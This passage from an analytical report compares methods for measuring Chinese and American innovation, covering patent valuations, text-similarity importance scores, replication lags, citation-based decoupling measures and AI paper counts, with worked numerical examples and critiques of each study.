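M is the company's market value, r is the part of the share-price gain that the method attributes to patents, and N is the number of patents the company received that day. The method sets p, the probability of a grant, at 56%. It includes p because investors who expect a grant will already have priced in part of its value.

Suppose a company worth $10 billion receives one patent, and the method attributes a gain of 0.05%, or $5 million, to it. Since investors had already priced in 56% of the patent's value, the $5 million represents the other 44%, and the patent is worth about $11.4 million.

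Fang and colleagues used Kogan and his co-authors' estimates of patent value for American companies and applied the same method to listed Chinese companies. In both countries, patents in all seven branches of AI were worth more on average than non-AI patents, and the premium was generally larger in software than in hardware. Fang and colleagues argue that the premium is hard to reconcile with the view that companies file only to collect subsidies.

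The evidence is weaker than it looks. The method assumes that a patent never reduces a company's value, so every estimate is positive, even for a worthless patent. Only the difference between AI patents and others is informative, and that may partly reflect who owns them. The formula multiplies the percentage gain by the company's market value, so a 0.05% gain is worth 100 times more at a $1 trillion company than at a $10 billion one. Fang and colleagues compare simple averages, and very large companies hold many of the AI patents. Comparing AI and other patents within the same company would be more convincing.

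Company size also complicates their finding that the average patent is worth more in the United States than in China. They attribute the gap to differences in market size and capitalization, so it isn't evidence that American inventions are better.

A share price also reflects everything a patent brings its owner, including government support. Verluise notes that some Chinese companies file patents to qualify as "national high-tech enterprises", which lowers their tax bill. Investors could reasonably pay more for a company's shares because a patent helps it qualify, even if the invention is useless.

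Finally, the method works only for listed companies, which excludes seven of the ten largest holders of Chinese AI patents: Huawei, State Grid and the five universities. Stanford SCCEI writes that the premium extends to universities' patents, but share prices can't show that.

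## Judging patents by their text: why two large studies disagree

Researchers can judge which patents brought something new by comparing how they describe their inventions. Every patent has such a description, even if no other patent cites it and its owner has no listed shares. Two large studies of China that did this reached conclusions that seem to conflict. Boeing and colleagues found that Chinese patenting had become narrower and less innovative over time. Lerner and colleagues, in *Chinese Sputnik Moments?*, found no decline in the quality of Chinese patents in critical technologies relative to American ones.

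### Different from the past, similar to the future

The method comes from research on American history. *Measuring Technological Innovation over the Long Run* (Kelly, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2021) traced waves of invention since 1840 by comparing the texts of US patents. Like Bergeaud and Verluise's measure of radicalness, its score is high if a patent differs from earlier ones, which suggests a new idea, and resembles later ones, which suggests others took it up.

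When Lerner and colleagues built their dataset of Chinese patents, they calculated the score as follows.

1. Software records how often each word appears in a patent, as a share of all the words in it.
2. It gives less weight to words that were already common before either of the two patents it is comparing. For a patent from 1990 and one from 2000, it checks how common each word was up to 1989.
3. It gives each pair of patents a similarity between 0 (no words in common) and 1 (the same words in the same proportions).
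4. It adds up a patent's similarities to the patents of the next ten years and divides the total by its similarities to those of the previous five.

importance = forward similarity / backward similarity

The cut-off date in the second step matters because the words used to describe a successful invention become common later. If the software used today's word counts, it would treat "blockchain" as an ordinary word even in the first patent to mention it.

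Suppose patents A and B both have a similarity of 0.3 to each of ten later patents, so each has a forward similarity of 3. Patent A has a similarity of 0.1 to each of ten earlier patents, which gives it a backward similarity of 1 and a score of 3. Patent B has a similarity of 0.3 to each of the earlier patents, which gives it a backward similarity of 3 and a score of 1. A scores higher because it is less similar to the earlier patents, even though the later patents resemble both equally.

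If twice as many people file patents in the following years, both scores double, although neither invention has changed. Raw scores from different years are therefore not comparable when patenting grows as fast as it has in China, so researchers have to compare patents from the same year or adjust for the growth.

Kelly and colleagues' results for the United States look sensible. The patents with the highest scores, which they count as breakthroughs, cluster in electricity and transport in the 1880s, in chemicals and electricity in the 1920s and 1930s, and in computers and communications since the 1980s. Citations couldn't have produced such a long series because, as the American Economic Association points out, the US patent office only began to record them consistently after 1947.

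### From words to meanings

Counting key phrases can show that a field's old and new patents use different phrases, but not how different those phrases are. Boeing and colleagues illustrate this weakness with two hypothetical fields in which all the new patents are about electric vehicles. The old patents are about automobiles in the first field and horse carriages in the second. The second field has clearly changed more, but a phrase count can't show this.

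Boeing and colleagues used embeddings instead. An embedding is a list of numbers, 768 in this case, that a language model assigns to a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Each list defines a direction in space, and the usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two directions:

similarity = (x · y) / (|x| |y|)

The similarity equals 1 when the two directions are the same. Boeing and colleagues' model gave "automobile" and "electric vehicle" a similarity of 0.93, and "horse carriage" and "electric vehicle" a similarity of 0.90. They consider this 0.03 difference large because similarities between pairs of Chinese patent abstracts have a standard deviation of only about 0.01. This comparison is loose, since similarities between short phrases may vary more than those between whole abstracts.

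*Patent Text and Long-Run Innovation Dynamics* (2024) provides better evidence for embeddings. It compared several methods with the judgments of experts and laypeople about which patents were similar, and modern language models matched these judgments much better than word counts did. However, Boeing and colleagues embedded only each patent's abstract, while Lerner and colleagues counted words in the full text, including the detailed description and the legal claims.

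### A decline across all fields

Boeing and colleagues analysed 11.3 million invention patent applications that CNIPA received between 1985 and 2019. They sorted these into about 75,000 narrow technology classes and calculated the average position of each class's patents in the space of meanings. They then modelled how this centre moves. In its simplest form, their equation is

μ(t+1) = ρ μ(t) + Σ pᵢ xᵢ + error

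Here μ(t) is the centre of the field in year t, ρ measures how strongly the old centre carries over into the next year, xᵢ is the embedding of patent i, and the weight pᵢ is that patent's importance. If vehicle patents drift from petrol engines towards batteries, an early battery patent gets a positive weight and a carburettor patent a negative one. The full version also lets up to ten related fields, as well as American patents in the same field, influence the centre. In practice, Boeing and colleagues measured the movement by averaging three years on each side.

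This model's main advantage over Kelly and colleagues' ratio is that it estimates all the weights in a field together. Suppose one inventor has a good idea and 20 others file slight variations on it in the same year. All 21 patents differ from earlier patents and resemble later ones, so each gets a high ratio. The joint model divides the credit for changing the field among them.

Positive and negative weights roughly cancel out, so the average importance of all patents is close to zero every year and is uninformative. Boeing and colleagues therefore tracked the average among patents with positive weights, which fell over time. They say it fell because fields were changing more slowly, leaving less change to attribute to patents, and because fields were more crowded. In 2005, the average patent had around 100 others in its class and year, and by 2019 it had about seven times as many.

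The second reason has little to do with quality. If a field moves as far as before but seven times as many patents contribute, the average contribution must shrink, even if every inventor is as good as ever.

Crowding may also exaggerate the first reason. Boeing and colleagues measure how fast a field changes by comparing its centre in one three-year period with its centre in the next. In a class with five patents a year, the centre moves a lot by chance. As the number of patents grows, these chance movements shrink, so the field appears to change more slowly. Boeing and colleagues found that most classes that became more crowded also became less innovative, and that most that became less crowded became more innovative. A real exhaustion of ideas would produce the same pattern, so we can't use it to work out how much of the slowdown is genuine.

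The number of breakthrough patents kept growing, but more slowly. Boeing and colleagues define a breakthrough as a patent whose importance is above a fixed threshold, such as the top 1%, 5% or 10% of patents from all years. The number grew by 15–20% a year in the early 2000s. Growth slowed steadily from 2005, ending at a quarter to a third of its earlier rate, or roughly 4–7% a year. Because crowding lowers scores, it was harder for later patents to reach the fixed threshold.

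Patenting has also become narrower since the early 2000s, with each field's new patents depending more on that field's own past and less on ideas from related fields. American knowledge lost influence as well. In the 1980s and 1990s, about 30% of Chinese patents influenced their field more than American patents did, according to the model. That share rose to just under 60% by 2010 and then levelled off.

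New entrants used to file slightly more important patents than experienced applicants, but this advantage had almost disappeared by 2019. Patents from state-owned companies had the highest average importance from about 2005, while those from foreign applicants were less important than average. Boeing and colleagues suggest that foreign companies may file in China mainly to protect goods they export there, and such patents would give Chinese inventors little to build on.

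### Do important patents go with productive companies?

Boeing and colleagues checked whether their scores measure anything useful by comparing them with other indicators. The average patent received only 0.44 citations, but patents at the 90th percentile of importance received 0.11 more than those at the 10th. Patents above the median were also two to three percentage points more likely to be granted.

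They then matched patents to the accounts of about 439,000 Chinese companies from 1998 to 2007, of which about 16,000 had patents. Each additional patent in the top 2% by importance was associated with 0.40% higher productivity, meaning output for a given amount of labour and capital, compared with only 0.03% for a patent in the top half. The association strengthens with the score, as it should if the score measures importance. For each additional patent in the top 2% by citations, productivity was 0.14% higher.

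This shows that productive companies own more important patents, but not that the patents made them productive. When Boeing and colleagues compared each company with itself over time, the figure for a top-2% patent fell from 0.40% to 0.09%, which is not statistically different from zero. The association with total output shrank from 5.4% to 0.7% but remained significant. The company data also end in 2007, before most of the growth in Chinese patenting, so they can't be used to check whether the scores still meant the same thing in 2019.

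### No relative decline in critical technologies

Lerner and colleagues studied almost 14 million domestic Chinese patent publications, focusing on the 14 technologies that the US Defense Department considers critical, such as AI, hypersonics, biotechnology and space technology. Patent offices don't use these categories. *Sputnik Moments* (Lerner, Narain and colleagues, 2025), an earlier presentation of the study, explains how the team found the relevant patents.

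They started with American patents linked to Defense Department funding. For each technology, they listed the patent classes that covered 80% of these patents, and two- and three-word phrases that appeared only with that technology. A Chinese or American patent qualified if it belonged mainly to one of these classes and had at least one of the phrases in its title or abstract.

This selects technologies as the American military describes them. A Chinese inventor who takes an approach that the Pentagon has never funded may use different phrases, and the patent may then be missing from the sample. The remaining Chinese patents probably resemble American work more than the average Chinese patent in the same field does, which could make China look more advanced than it is or leave out its most original inventions.

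Lerner and colleagues then compared quality in four ways, three of which they had described in the presentation. They looked for two-word phrases that mark technologies that proved disruptive. They identified the 10% of each country's patents with the highest Kelly scores. They also pooled Chinese and American patents in each critical technology and recalculated the scores. The fourth measure is probably a patent's closeness to current science, since Ostertag (2026) also reports results on this in *Fact of the Week*, a summary of the study for ITIF.

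The pooled scores are the most useful for comparing the two countries. If each country has its own top tenth, those tenths can't show which country's patents are better. A score that uses only Chinese patents also rewards imitation, because an idea borrowed from an American patent looks new if nobody in China has patented it before. With pooled patents, the American original is among the earlier patents against which the copy is compared. But the comparison depends on Google's machine translations of the Chinese patents. If the translation uses an unusual English term for a familiar idea, a copy may look more original than it is.

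According to Ostertag, Chinese patents gained textual importance relative to American ones in almost all the critical technologies between 2006 and 2021. The results for the later years are more provisional, because a patent from 2021 can be compared with only a few years of later patents, rather than the more than a decade available for one from 2010.

*Forget DeepSeek. China's real 'Sputnik moment' is happening on campus* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that the disruptive phrases appeared in less than 2% of Chinese critical-technology patents in the early 1990s and in 16% by 2022, when they appeared in roughly 20% of American ones. A follower can raise its share by entering fashionable fields, because a patent that uses the vocabulary of deep learning five years after its American counterparts did still counts as disruptive.

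The comparison is probably also biased against China, because Lerner and colleagues' dataset includes Chinese applications that never led to a grant. In the 2024 version, about 60% of the Chinese publications were applications, while the American patents had all passed examination. If rejected and abandoned applications are worse on average, granted Chinese patents should compare better with American ones than the study suggests.

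### Patents and top scientific articles

Lerner and colleagues also checked whether Chinese patents track scientific progress. For each critical technology and year, they compared a weighted patent count with the number of top scientific articles. The slope of the relationship was 0.98 in China and 0.51 in the United States. Differences in top articles accounted for 48% of the variation in patenting in China and 15% in the United States. Lerner and colleagues take this as evidence that Chinese patents are a reasonable indicator of innovation.

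A close link between patents and top science would be surprising if companies and universities had filed only to collect subsidies. But Chinese patents and articles both grew rapidly over these decades, and any two series that rise together will be correlated. A stronger test would compare technologies within the same year, or check whether a jump in articles precedes a jump in patents.

The link may also be stronger in China because the same institutions produce both articles and patents. Ostertag reports that universities filed 27% of Chinese critical-technology patents but only 3.3% of American ones. A Chinese laboratory that gets a large grant may publish more articles and file more patents, whereas in the United States a university might publish the article and a company might file the patent years later.

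More than half of the Chinese critical-technology patents came from private companies, and only 4% from state-owned companies and the government. Fewer than one in ten involved an inventor with American experience or training. Josh Lerner told Osmonbekov that his team had expected a few large companies such as Huawei and Tencent to dominate, but found that patenting was spread much more widely.

The 4% share of patents attributed to state-owned companies may be too low. In the 2024 dataset, Lerner and colleagues identified these companies by matching the names of patent owners to a commercial list, which can miss subsidiaries with unfamiliar names. Boeing and colleagues instead used records of who had invested in each company. Even if the 4% is correct, state-owned companies' patents could still be the most important on average, as Boeing and colleagues found.

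### Whether the findings conflict

The two studies differ in almost every choice that could affect the result.

| | Boeing and colleagues | Lerner and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Technologies | All fields | 14 critical technologies |
| Period | Applications from 1985 to 2019 | Importance from 2006 to 2021, disruptive phrases up to 2022 |
| Text method | Embeddings of abstracts | Mainly word counts and phrases |
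| Compared with | China's own past | American patents of the same period |
| Result | Important patents became less important | No decline relative to American patents |

The difference in benchmark alone could explain the disagreement. Suppose the average quality score falls from 40 in 2005 to 36 in 2020 for Chinese patents, and from 80 to 48 for American ones. Chinese quality has dropped by a tenth, but it has risen from 50% to 75% of the American level. Researchers could correctly report either a decline or catch-up, depending on which measure they used.

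Something like this may have happened. Boeing and colleagues found that American patenting had also become more crowded and less innovative since 1976. Chinese fields in 2010 were changing about as fast as American ones had in the mid-1990s. If American fields kept slowing after that, Chinese fields were changing faster by 2010. That wouldn't mean China was ahead, because a follower's fields can change quickly by taking up technology that others have already explored.

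For the gap to close while quality fell in both countries, American quality would have had to fall faster. Boeing and colleagues' published comparison doesn't establish whether it did. They suggest applying their full method to American patents, which would be the most direct way to find out whether the two studies really conflict.

The choice of technologies explains only part of the disagreement. Boeing and colleagues found big differences between fields when they compared 2000–2010 with 2011–2019. In the broad group that includes computing, 28% of patents were in classes that became more innovative, compared with 34% in electrical technology and only 2% in drilling and mining. Critical technologies are probably concentrated in the fields that did better. But around 70% of the computing group's patents were in classes that became less innovative, so the decline wasn't confined to old industries.

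The difference in text methods may matter more. Lerner and colleagues don't lower a patent's score when there are similar patents from the same year. If quotas led Chinese applicants to file many variations on each good idea, all the variations could score well, and average quality would seem steady. Under Boeing and colleagues' method, scores would fall. Lerner and colleagues' method is therefore weakest at detecting the kind of inflation that critics of Chinese patents worry about most, but Boeing and colleagues' method can make healthy competition in a growing field look like a decline in quality.

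Lerner and colleagues' study is more relevant to how far China is behind the United States because it compares the two countries directly. Its results fit with Bergeaud and Verluise's finding that the gap in frontier technologies has narrowed but remains. Boeing and colleagues' study is more useful for judging how much additional Chinese patents contribute to innovation. It finds that another thousand patents add less than they used to, so growth in the patent count overstates growth in innovation, even if the average Chinese patent is catching up with the average American one.

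### Unused and secret patents

A text score can show that a patent was new and that later patents resemble it, but not whether the invention works, what it costs or whether anyone uses it. Dan Wang, a China analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, raised this objection in an email to Osmonbekov. Wang said that Chinese universities commercialize few of their patents and file few abroad, while companies such as Nvidia and Google do exceptionally strong research in the United States. Wang expects China to narrow the gap in patent indicators but not in overall technological leadership.

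University patents are numerous enough for this to matter. At the end of 2023, Chinese universities held 794,000 valid invention patents, or 19.8% of the national total (Xu and Fan, 2024, *Only profitable university patents boost progress*). Even the harshest correction, removing every university patent, would leave China with most of its patents. It would cut the Chinese total in critical technologies by 27% and the American total by 3.3%, lowering the ratio of Chinese to American patents by about a quarter.

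Wang's point about foreign filings is weaker, because a university with no customers abroad has little reason to patent there. The low rate of commercialization is a better reason for doubt, though it concerns China's ability to turn inventions into products more than the quality of the inventions.

Public data also leave out patents that governments keep secret, which could distort the comparison in fields such as hypersonics. To examine this, Lerner and colleagues took patents that China and the United States had declassified and looked for never-secret counterparts with an inventor in common, the same owner or patent class, and a similar technical focus. They found counterparts for 89% of the Chinese patents and 74% of the American ones. In both countries, 90% of the declassified patents had an inventor who also held public patents. The largest Chinese owners were the China Academy of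 Space Technology, Northwestern Polytechnical University and China Electronics Technology Group, and the largest American ones were the Navy, the Army and the defence company Raytheon.

Public patents are therefore a fair guide to the topics that secret research covered in the past. They are a less certain guide to the most advanced secret work, because governments presumably declassify their least sensitive patents first.

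## How fast each side copies the other, and who learns from whom

Researchers can also compare the texts of patents to estimate the time between a new idea appearing in one country's patents and similar patents appearing in another's. Bruegel, an economics think tank in Brussels, has estimated these lags for China, the United States and the European Union. Other researchers have counted citations between Chinese and American patents to measure how much each country's inventors draw on the other's work.

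### From a new idea to similar patents elsewhere

*Which companies are ahead in frontier innovation on critical technologies?* (García-Herrero, Krystyanczuk and Schindowski, 2025) explains how Bruegel identifies new ideas, and Bruegel's *What can Europe learn from China's critical-tech innovation push?* (2025) adds the time lags.

1. The researchers collect patents on AI, semiconductors and quantum computing from 2019 to 2023. They use the American and European patent offices and the international applications that WIPO handles. They leave out Chinese domestic filings because subsidies have inflated their number.
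2. A large language model reads each patent's abstract and identifies the innovation.
3. A patent counts as a "radical novelty" if no patent granted since 1979 contains the same innovation and at least five later patents do.
4. For each novelty, the researchers measure the time from its publication to the appearance of similar technology in another region's patents. They then average these delays.

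Few patents pass the test for radical novelty in step 3. About 39 of Baidu's 11,879 AI patents (0.33%) passed, compared with six of 63 from Stanley Robotics, a small French company.

### Who has the new ideas

China published far more AI patents than the United States between 2019 and 2023, and its annual number rose from about 29,000 to almost 63,000. But the United States led in radical novelties, with China second and the EU a distant third. The American number rose from 298 to 571 over the same period, and the EU's from 70 to 90. If China was second in 2023, it had between 90 and 571, so the EU's share of the three-way total was between 7% and 12%.

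It is less clear whether China was catching up. Bruegel reports that China was getting closer to the United States in AI, but García-Herrero and colleagues say the American surge ran contrary to the trend in China. If American novelties nearly doubled and Chinese ones didn't, the gap widened.

The method probably understates China's share. American companies can qualify with US patents, while Chinese companies have to file abroad, which they rarely do. García-Herrero and colleagues argue that competition in these technologies is so international that serious innovators will file abroad. That is plausible for Huawei but less so for companies that sell only in China. García-Herrero and colleagues also acknowledge that some Chinese companies may keep their progress secret to avoid American sanctions. And if an idea first appears in a patent filed only in China, a later American patent on it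 can still count as novel.

China and the United States lead in different parts of AI. China had 55% of the three-way total in AI for drones and other aircraft, and more than 40% in computer vision for surveillance and autonomous systems. *Radical Novelties in Critical Technologies* (García Herrero, 2026) also lists image processing as a Chinese strength, and machine learning, language processing and generative AI as American strengths.

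The American lead in generative AI is based on few patents. Among the ten American companies with the most AI novelties, only Nvidia (9%) and Adobe (7%) had more than a trivial share of theirs in generative AI. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is in the American top ten, and DeepSeek isn't in the Chinese one. These figures therefore reflect cameras, drones and business software more than chatbots.

The EU trails both the United States and China in AI patents and in novelties. In a report for CEPS, another Brussels think tank, Balland and Renda (2026) find that the United States and China together account for more than half of the world's AI patenting. The EU's leading innovators include the telecoms companies Ericsson and Nokia and the engineering group Siemens. The EU comes close to China only in niches such as AI ethics and explainable models, where it had 18% of the novelties to China's 20%.

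### Six months for China, up to two years for Europe

Chinese patents replicated American and European AI novelties in about six months on average, according to Bruegel. American patents also replicated Chinese novelties quickly. EU patents took 18 to 24 months to replicate novelties from China or the United States in all three technologies. Novelties from one EU country took at least as long to reach another EU country as Chinese novelties did.

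The European figure is uncertain. Four months earlier, Bruegel's *What Europe must learn from China’s ascent in critical technologies* (2025) had put the EU's average delay at about a year and China's at less than half that. In both estimates, Europe takes more than twice as long as China, so the ranking is more reliable than the number of months.

China took about twice as long to replicate American novelties in semiconductors as in AI. Bruegel connects this with American export controls, which mostly target chips. But chip technology may simply take longer to develop. Comparing China's lag in chips before and after the controls would be a better test.

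### Whether a short lag means copying

Bruegel treats these delays as "spillovers", meaning that ideas spread from one region to another. But two companies working on the same problem may reach the same solution independently, and text similarity can't show whether one learned from the other.

This is a serious problem because patent applications can stay secret for up to 18 months after filing. Suppose an American company files in January 2020 and its application becomes public in July 2021. A similar Chinese application becomes public six months later, in January 2022. If it also took 18 months to publish, the Chinese company filed it in July 2020, a year before it could have read the American one. The Chinese company therefore didn't copy the patent, though it may have learned of the idea from a scientific paper, a product or a new employee, or had the idea itself.

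By the same arithmetic, a European application that becomes public 18 to 24 months after the American one was first filed up to six months after the American one became public. Copying from patents could therefore explain Europe's long lag more easily than China's short one. If Bruegel instead dates the similar patents by filing date, six months would be a real response time.

If the lag is measured to the first similar patent, it also depends on how many patents each side files. If similar patents appear at random, four times a year in China and once a year in Europe, the average wait for the first one is three months in China and 12 in Europe, even if their inventors are equally quick. Since the EU files the fewest AI patents, this could explain part of its lag, including the slow spread between EU countries. Bruegel instead suggests that the causes are fragmented markets, a shortage of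 cash-rich technology companies, dependence on public funding, and regulation. These may be why Europe has fewer patents in the first place.

An average delay also leaves out ideas that a region never replicates. A region that replicates 20 of 100 novelties within six months looks faster than one that replicates 60 within 18 months, although the second has replicated three times as many. And if the search for similar patents stops at the end of 2023, a novelty from January 2022 can't have a measured lag of more than two years. This cutoff would shorten the average lags, Europe's more than China's.

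Even a real six-month lag in patents wouldn't mean that China's products are six months behind. A company can patent an invention long before it has a working product, and some products depend on many small improvements that never count as radical novelties. A rival could match every novel idea in the patents of ASML, a Dutch company, and still be unable to build its machines for printing the most advanced chips. ASML has a near-monopoly on these machines, yet it isn't among the EU's ten leading sources of novelties in semiconductors.

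Bruegel's lags are good evidence that Chinese and American companies work on many of the same problems at nearly the same time, but weak evidence of who copies whom. They also measure something different from the lags between AI models.

### Citations per available patent

Citations record a direct link between two patents, although a lawyer or examiner may have added it. Han, Jiang and Mei (2022), in *Mapping U.S.-China Technology Decoupling, Innovation, and Firm Performance*, devised a measure that Fang and colleagues apply to AI under the name "relative citation propensity". For Chinese patents that cite American ones, it is

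p = (citations to US patents / US patents available) / (citations to Chinese patents / Chinese patents available)

The available patents are those the country's patent office granted before the year in question. A value of 1 means Chinese patents cite an available American patent as often as an available Chinese one. A value below 1 means they cite the Chinese one more often.

Suppose there are 6 million American patents and 4 million Chinese ones. This year's Chinese patents cite American patents 3,000 times and Chinese ones 20,000 times. That is a rate of 0.05% for American patents and 0.5% for Chinese ones, so p, the ratio of the two, is 0.1. This year's American patents cite Chinese patents 2,000 times and American ones 60,000 times. Those rates are 0.05% and 1%, so p is 0.05. Inventors in both countries strongly favour domestic patents, but relative to their domestic citation rates,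 Chinese inventors cite American patents twice as much as American inventors cite Chinese ones.

Fang and colleagues find that p has risen in both directions since about 2005, for both AI and other patents. Chinese AI patents cite American patents more intensively than other Chinese patents do, while American AI patents cite Chinese patents less intensively than other American patents do. The imbalance is largest in fields that depend on algorithms and data, and smaller in hardware. They conclude that the two countries are not separating in AI, and that China relies more on the United States than the United States does on China.

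Dividing by the number of available patents stops China's patent boom from automatically making its inventors look more self-sufficient, but it distorts the comparison if many of the additional patents are worthless. In the example, suppose subsidies double the Chinese total to 8 million and nobody cites the new patents. Chinese patents' propensity to cite American ones rises from 0.1 to 0.2, and the American propensity to cite Chinese ones falls from 0.05 to 0.025. China now looks eight times as reliant on the United States as the United States is on China, up from twice, although no inventor has changed what they cite.

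Inflated patent numbers could therefore explain why Chinese patents appear to rely more on American ones over time. The increase in how often American patents cite Chinese ones is better evidence of growing integration, because inflation pushes that figure down. Inflation also doesn't affect the comparison between Chinese AI patents and other Chinese patents, because both use the same totals.

That comparison has a different weakness, which is that the totals include patents of every kind, while AI patents mostly have reason to cite other AI patents. In 2014, AI's share of new patents was five times as large in the United States as in China, so an AI inventor in either country had far more American work to cite. This would have exaggerated the imbalance in the 2010s. It would matter much less by the end of 2023, when AI made up 11–12% of both countries' accumulated patents in Fang and colleagues'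 data.

Citations from other countries offer a way around each side's preference for its own patents. *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) measures the technology gap in each field as

gap = citations to US patents / (citations to US patents + citations to Chinese patents)

and counts only citations from third countries. If they cite American patents 900 times and Chinese ones 100 times, the gap is 0.9. However, this measure doesn't adjust for the number or age of the patents, so an old leader can keep a high score long after a newcomer has caught up.

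### More integration, less dependence

Han and colleagues combined the two propensities into two scores:

decoupling = 1 − (p_CU + p_UC) / 2

dependence = p_CU − p_UC

Here p_CU is the propensity of Chinese patents to cite American ones, and p_UC is the propensity of American patents to cite Chinese ones. Decoupling is 1 if neither country's patents ever cite the other's, and 0 if both countries' patents cite the other's as readily as their own. Dependence is positive if China relies on the United States more than the United States relies on China.

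Looking at all technologies, Han and colleagues found that decoupling had declined steadily since 2000, while China's dependence rose until 2009 and then fell. Fang and colleagues mistakenly cite the study as evidence that integration, rather than dependence, rose and then weakened. The 2022 version found signs of increasing separation in 2018 and 2019, though Han and colleagues considered the period too short for firm conclusions. In their summary of the published study, *Mapping U.S.–China Technology Decoupling* (2026), which has data up to 2021, they again describe integration as steadily increasing.

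Dependence can fall while citations increase in both directions. If p_CU rises from 0.10 to 0.12 and p_UC from 0.02 to 0.08, decoupling falls from 0.94 to 0.90 and dependence from 0.08 to 0.04. Dependence falls in this example because American inventors' use of Chinese work grows by more than Chinese inventors' use of American work.

On average, inventors in China and the United States cited the other country's available patents at only about 7% of the rate at which they cited their own. This gives a decoupling score of 0.93, compared with 0.51 between the United States and the EU. Low-value Chinese patents don't seem to drive the trends, because Han and colleagues found similar patterns when they kept only Chinese patents whose owners had paid to renew them at least three times.

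Han and colleagues' results by field look harder to reconcile with Fang and colleagues' findings on AI. Chinese and American technology were more separate in machine learning, neural networks, drones and other new fields than in older ones, and China's dependence fell faster in the new fields. In drones, the dependence score was negative by 2019, meaning that American patents drew more on Chinese ones than the reverse. Fang and colleagues define AI much more broadly, including a lot of general software and hardware. Han and colleagues found China most dependent in fields that included software, semiconductors and smartphones, so the broader definition could explain much of the difference. Fang and colleagues also compare AI with other patents, while Han and colleagues follow dependence over time, and China can start out more dependent in one field than in others and still catch up quickly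 there.

Decoupling and dependence also appear to influence each other. In fields where China depended less on the United States, decoupling tended to increase the following year. Where decoupling increased, China's dependence tended to be higher two years later. Han and colleagues suggest that Chinese companies develop technology independently once they have learned enough, then fall behind when a new wave of technology arrives and have to learn again. These are correlations over two decades, and something else could have caused both changes.

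Chinese companies in fields that became more separate filed more patents, but their productivity, profits and market value suffered. Han and colleagues call this "reinventing the wheel". A rise in Chinese patents can therefore be a sign that companies are duplicating foreign work they can no longer build on. American sanctions made the targeted companies and those that built on their technology less profitable and less inventive, but companies whose technology the targeted fields drew on became more productive and did more original research.

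None of this evidence can show the full effect of the chip controls the United States introduced in October 2022. Han and colleagues' data end in 2021. Fang and colleagues' data run to 2023, but many patents granted that year describe work from before the controls.

### The growing weight of Chinese knowledge

Boeing and colleagues found that American patents lost influence in China during the 2000s, while Han and colleagues found that China became more dependent on the United States in the same decade. Both can be right because Han and colleagues adjust for the number of patents available. As Chinese patents multiplied, domestic work could shape more of what Chinese inventors did, even as the average American patent became more attractive to cite than the average Chinese one.

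Boeing and colleagues' text method may also attribute a change in the field to a Chinese adaptation of an American invention, whereas a citation to the original would show that the adaptation built on it.

*The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation* (Chen and Esposito, 2026) traces the science behind Chinese patents. It matches scientific phrases in 6.4 million patents to earlier papers and divides the credit for each phrase among the countries that produced those papers. China's share of the credit rose from 1% in 2000 to 26% in 2025, while the American share fell from 32% to 17%. China overtook the United States in 2021, and by 2025 it was also ahead in AI and semiconductors. The United States kept a small lead in biotechnology, quantum technology and high-performance computing.

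These shares partly reflect how much each country publishes. If Chinese scientists write twice as many papers about neural networks, China gets more credit for every patent that mentions neural networks, even if the inventors still learn from American papers. Translation is a smaller concern. When Chen and Esposito compared Chinese patents with the American versions of the same inventions, China's share was 23% using the Chinese documents and 21% using the American ones.

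To account for publishing volume, they also assigned each phrase to the country that first published it. In 2025, 41% of phrases that were more than ten years old when they appeared in a patent came from the United States and 3% came from China, and these shares had barely changed over time. Among newer phrases, China's share rose from 7% in 2000 to 46% in 2025, while the American share fell from 21% to 12%.

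The figure for new phrases probably overstates China's lead in new ideas. It counts a minor variation the same as a major discovery, and Chinese universities often publish and patent the same work, which automatically links their patents to Chinese papers. But the split between old and new ideas helps explain why Fang and colleagues still find that Chinese AI patents rely on American ones. Their measure counts citations to American patents of any age, so it would show continued reliance on older American work even if most of the newer ideas came from China.

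Fang and colleagues infer from the imbalance in patent citations that tighter restrictions on knowledge and technology would hurt China's AI innovation more than America's. This imbalance is weak evidence because patents are public. A Chinese engineer who loses access to American chips, software or laboratories can still read and cite American patents, so citations don't measure how much losing that access would hurt China.

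## AI papers, citations and researchers

Analysts compare countries' science by counting papers and the citations those papers receive. In AI, China now leads on most of these counts. According to the *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, China produced 17.8% of the world's AI papers in 2024 and the United States produced 7.3%. The two countries are much closer in counts of the most influential papers, and which one leads can depend on how analysts divide credit for joint work.

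### How to compute a country's share

Analysts first need a database of papers, and none is complete. NCSES's *Technical Appendix*, a guide to the US government's science statistics, cites a comparison of two of the largest, Scopus and Web of Science. Scopus had 27 million documents and Web of Science had 23 million, but only 18 million were in both, so a third of the documents in Scopus were missing from Web of Science.

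AI researchers present much of their best work at conferences such as NeurIPS, so the type of publication counted matters more in AI than in most sciences. In 2024, journals published about 124,000 AI papers and conferences about 62,000, according to Stanford HAI. Researchers posted a similar number in online repositories, often before formal publication. Counting only journals would miss about half of these papers. NCSES leaves conference papers out of its measure of highly cited articles, so that measure is a poor guide to AI research.

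The analyst then has to divide credit for papers with authors in several countries. Stanford HAI uses whole counting, which gives each country one full paper. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank in Canberra, uses fractional counting, which splits one credit among the authors and their institutions. Finally, the analyst can count every paper or only the most cited ones, such as the top 10%, the top 1% or the top 100.

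An invented example shows how much these choices matter. Researchers worldwide publish 200 papers in a year. Those in country A write 80, all without foreign partners. Those in country B write 50 without foreign partners and 40 joint papers, each with one partner country. Researchers elsewhere write the other 30. The most cited 10% consists of nine papers from A, five that B wrote without foreign partners and six of B's joint papers. B wrote both papers in the top 1% without foreign partners.

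| Papers counted | Credit for joint papers | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Whole | 80 | 90 |
| All | Split | 80 | 70 |
| Top 10% | Whole | 9 | 11 |
| Top 10% | Split | 9 | 8 |
| Top 1% | Either | 0 | 2 |

B leads in three rows and A in two, although every row uses the same papers. Whole counting favours countries whose researchers often work with foreigners, and counting only a narrow top tier favours countries with a few exceptional groups.

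A country's share of the top papers also depends on how many papers it publishes. *Has China caught up to the US in AI research?* (Min, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) removes this effect by dividing a country's number of top papers by the number it would have if its papers were average. In the paper's illustration, China publishes 80,000 papers, so 16,000 of them would be in the world's top 20% if they were average. If only 8,000 are, China scores 0.5.

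### The AI Index

Stanford HAI uses software to pick out English-language computer science papers about AI from OpenAlex, a free database. It found about 258,000 for 2024.

| AI research in 2024 | China | Europe | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of papers | 17.8% | 11.1% | 7.3% |
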